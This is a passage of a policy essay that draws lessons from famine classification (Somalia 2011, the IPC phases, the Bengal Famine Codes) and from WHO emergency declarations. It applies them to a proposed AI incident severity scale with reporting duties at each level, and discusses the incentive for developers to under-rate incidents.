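The standard example is Somalia in 2011, where the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July, after 11 months of escalating warnings, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. They also used two other methods to estimate how many people would have died without the emergency, but had less confidence in them. These methods gave lower totals, the lowest being 143,000.

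FSIN cites a finding that 43 percent of the deaths in Somalia's famine occurred before conditions met the criteria for Phase 5. That may not be the date of the declaration, 20 July 2011, but monthly estimates allow a rough check. Checchi and Robinson put excess deaths above 20,000 a month from May to October 2011, so more than 50,000 people, a fifth of the total, died in the 11 weeks before the declaration. At the 30,000 a month given in UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, the share would be about 30 percent. Adding the deaths from October 2010 to April 2011 makes around 40 percent plausible for the declaration too.

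The declaration brought more aid to southern Somalia. Aid had been very low for a year, and it rose substantially in September and October, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. Good rains and a sharp fall in cereal prices also helped end the famine. According to *Facing famine*, deaths had probably peaked before the declaration, although Checchi and Robinson's monthly estimates stay very high until October.

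Donors waited partly because they found it hard to act on a forecast that gave probabilities but no definite statement about future deaths. US anti-terrorism law also discouraged aid to areas controlled by the armed group Al-Shabaab, which itself restricted aid agencies. A famine declaration couldn't remove those obstacles, but it made inaction much harder to defend.

### When the money came earlier

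In two later droughts, donors provided emergency funding for Somalia before any famine occurred. FSIN reports that they gave $1.1 billion after analysts identified a risk of Famine in 2017, and $980 million after analysts projected famine in 2022.

| Crisis | What analysts announced | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2012 | famine under way, July 2011 | 258,000, southern and central Somalia only |
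| 2017 to 2019 | risk of Famine, 2017 | 79,600, whole country |
| 2022 to 2024 | projected famine, 2022 | 71,100, whole country |

The last two estimates come from Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*. They describe the response of 2017 to 2019 as more proactive than earlier ones. Early money probably saved many lives, but how many can't be determined from the table, because the droughts, food prices and access also differed. The estimates are also uncertain. The range for 2022 to 2024 is 28,200 to 125,100, and a different baseline raises the central figure to 104,700. Even at the low end, tens of thousands of people died in a crisis that most observers would call a success for early warning.

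The word "famine" still accounted for much of the response in both cases, since it appeared in the forecast instead of the finding. In 2016 and from 2018 to 2021, when between 400,000 and 600,000 Somalis were in Phase 4 each year, donors gave only about half as much. Needs were probably lower in those years, so some of the difference is reasonable, but people in Phase 4 already need help to stay alive.

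A famine forecast also doesn't stop aid budgets from shrinking. On 2 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited 2017 as proof that prevention works, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). He was appealing on behalf of Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia, where humanitarian plans were $2.8 billion short even though analysts had identified a credible risk of famine in parts of South Sudan. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) quotes an FAO official who said that aid to the five most threatened countries, including these three, had fallen by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025.

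### Two camps in South Darfur

In October 2026 the IPC announced no new famine, although surveyors had found 38 and 30.8 percent of children acutely malnourished, above the famine cut-off of 30 percent, in two camps for displaced people in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur. The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reports that child deaths there had also reached emergency levels.

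High malnutrition alone can't support a famine classification. The Famine Review Committee said there was too little survey data for a full analysis, so the IPC published an alert instead. In it, the IPC described a rapidly worsening situation and asked for large-scale, flexible funding. Across Greater Darfur, 13 of the 17 nutrition surveys since January had found critical levels of malnutrition. When a severely malnourished child also has medical complications, the risk of death without care can be as high as two in three. By August, health workers had treated only 26 percent of the children in Sudan who were expected to need this care. Donors had funded less than half of the year's appeal.

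The committee was right not to base a classification on only two camp surveys. But donors who wait for a classification are waiting for data, and the FAO official quoted by Schoenthaler warned that aid cuts were also undermining data collection. Less funding means fewer surveys, which makes it harder to reach the finding that would bring in more aid.

In May, 135,000 people in Sudan were in Phase 5 even without a new famine, according to the Associated Press's *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026).

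### What the top level hides

Only a small share of the people facing dangerous hunger are in Phase 5. In 2022, according to FSIN, 35 million people were in Phase 4 and 143.7 million in Phase 3, and some of them were already dying of the effects of hunger.

Attention to the top level can mislead. In an invented example, District A has 100,000 people and a death rate of 2.2 per 10,000 a day, while District B has a million people and a rate of 1.2. If the normal rate in both is 0.4, hunger and disease are killing 18 extra people a day in A and 80 in B. Yet A could be classified as in Famine and B as in Emergency, and television crews would go to A.

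Severity should still influence how donors divide aid. People in A are more than twice as likely to die as a result of the crisis, and each truckload of aid may save more lives there. But a donor who funds A and ignores B has treated a difference of degree as a difference in kind. The IPC tries to prevent this by telling analysts to stress that areas in Phase 4 also need life-saving help. The names of the phases make this harder to convey, because everybody knows what a famine is, while "Emergency" can also describe much smaller problems.

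An AI scale could have a worse version of the same problem. If its top level starts at a million deaths, as in the Delphi study, an incident in which a chatbot contributed to 50 suicides would fall in the middle of the scale and seem moderate.

### Levels that oblige someone to act

Colonial India had a famine scale with duties attached. Under the Famine Codes, a provincial government that declared a famine had to open relief works and hand out fixed rations. In 1943 famine killed up to three million people in Bengal, but the province never declared one. Amartya Sen recounts in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the governor told the viceroy Bengal hadn't made the declaration because it didn't have the food to supply the rations that the code prescribed.

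The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a possible "public health emergency of international concern" within 24 hours of assessing it. If the WHO's director-general declares an emergency, the recommendations that follow are only advice, but a country that restricts travel or trade much further than the WHO recommends has to explain why. Many governments impose restrictions anyway, so the country with the outbreak may be harmed by having reported it.

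Experts can hesitate to assign even a level with mostly advisory consequences if they expect others to overreact. During the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the WHO's emergency committee three times advised against declaring an international emergency before supporting a declaration in July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died. Its acting chair had said in June that a declaration offered little benefit and could do harm, since it might prompt border closures.

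The declaration also had no intermediate level. In January 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the committee asked the WHO to consider adding one. Governments later amended the regulations and added a level *above* the existing one, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force for most countries in September 2025. That may help in the next pandemic, but it doesn't help with an outbreak that warrants an alert short of a global alarm.

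### A ladder of consequences for AI

The table below illustrates how consequences could rise with the severity of an AI incident. Existing reporting deadlines already cover part of the notification step for some developers.

| Level | The developer must | The regulator must |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log the incident | do nothing |
| 2 | log it, and publish a total every three months | check a sample of the logs |
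| 3 | notify the regulator within a week, with a plan to stop the harm | accept the plan or demand changes within two weeks |
| 4 | notify the regulator within two days and preserve all records | share the report with regulators abroad, and decide within two weeks whether to restrict use |
| 5 | notify the regulator at once and suspend the feature or model involved | share the report at once, and extend or lift the suspension within two weeks |

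Most of the useful work happens at levels below the highest. Level 3, like Phase 3 in famine classification, requires somebody to act on the harm while it is still limited rather than wait for a catastrophe.

This version leaves out magnitude, the number of people affected, which the IPC would use to handle a case like the Grok images. Gomez and colleagues rated that case at level 3 in one of their accounts, so the regulator would receive a plan but have no duty to tell other countries. A rule could apply the duties of level 4 to any level 3 harm that affects more than 10,000 people, while keeping the grade at 3. At the reported peak of 6,700 images an hour, and assuming ten images per victim, the case would have passed that threshold in about 15 hours.

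Weak evidence shouldn't delay notification or sharing, because a regulator abroad may hold the record that settles the case. A lasting restriction on a product needs better evidence, since it also takes the product away from people who use it safely.

### Automatic duties and the pressure to under-rate

Automatic duties are quick and predictable, and a company can't get out of them by lobbying case by case. But when developers grade their own incidents, expensive duties give them a reason to grade too low. Suppose a level 5 grade forces a company to switch off a feature for two weeks, at a cost of $20 million, and the regulator discovers one in four under-rated incidents. A company that compared only these costs would grade honestly if the fine for under-rating were above $80 million. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million. If the higher grade required only a notification that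 took $50,000 of staff time, a fine just above $200,000 would be enough.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and some of their staff would refuse to sign a false grade. Still, the comparison suggests making the less burdensome steps automatic and letting the regulator decide on restrictions. Facts that are hard to dispute, such as a death or the number of accounts affected, would trigger logging, notifying and sharing. The regulator would assess the case itself, so a developer that under-rated an incident would gain some time but couldn't rule out a restriction.

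That arrangement moves the pressure to the regulator, which may not want to shut down a popular product or a national champion. If it had to restrict everything at level 4, it could avoid assigning that grade, as Bengal did, and if it had complete freedom, it could act as the donors did in 2011. The ladder's requirement to decide by a deadline is a compromise. It would work better if the regulator also had to publish its reasons, because outsiders could then check a claim such as "We left the feature on because the developer has fixed the fault."

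The suspension at level 5 is the hardest part to defend, because attaching the heaviest automatic consequence to the most important grade gives developers a strong motive to stop at level 4. Limiting the suspension to two weeks makes it less severe, but the motive would still be strong. The argument for keeping the suspension is that a system that is killing people could kill many more while officials deliberate. A better trigger would be an event that investigators can confirm without grading anything, such as a second death from the same fault, so that developers couldn't avoid the suspension by choosing a lower level.

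Capability thresholds create the same pressure, because crossing one commits a company to costly safeguards. Anthropic avoided part of the problem by applying protections to Claude Opus 4 early, but a company with less money, or one facing a rival about to release a model, would have a stronger incentive to conclude that its own model hadn't crossed the threshold.
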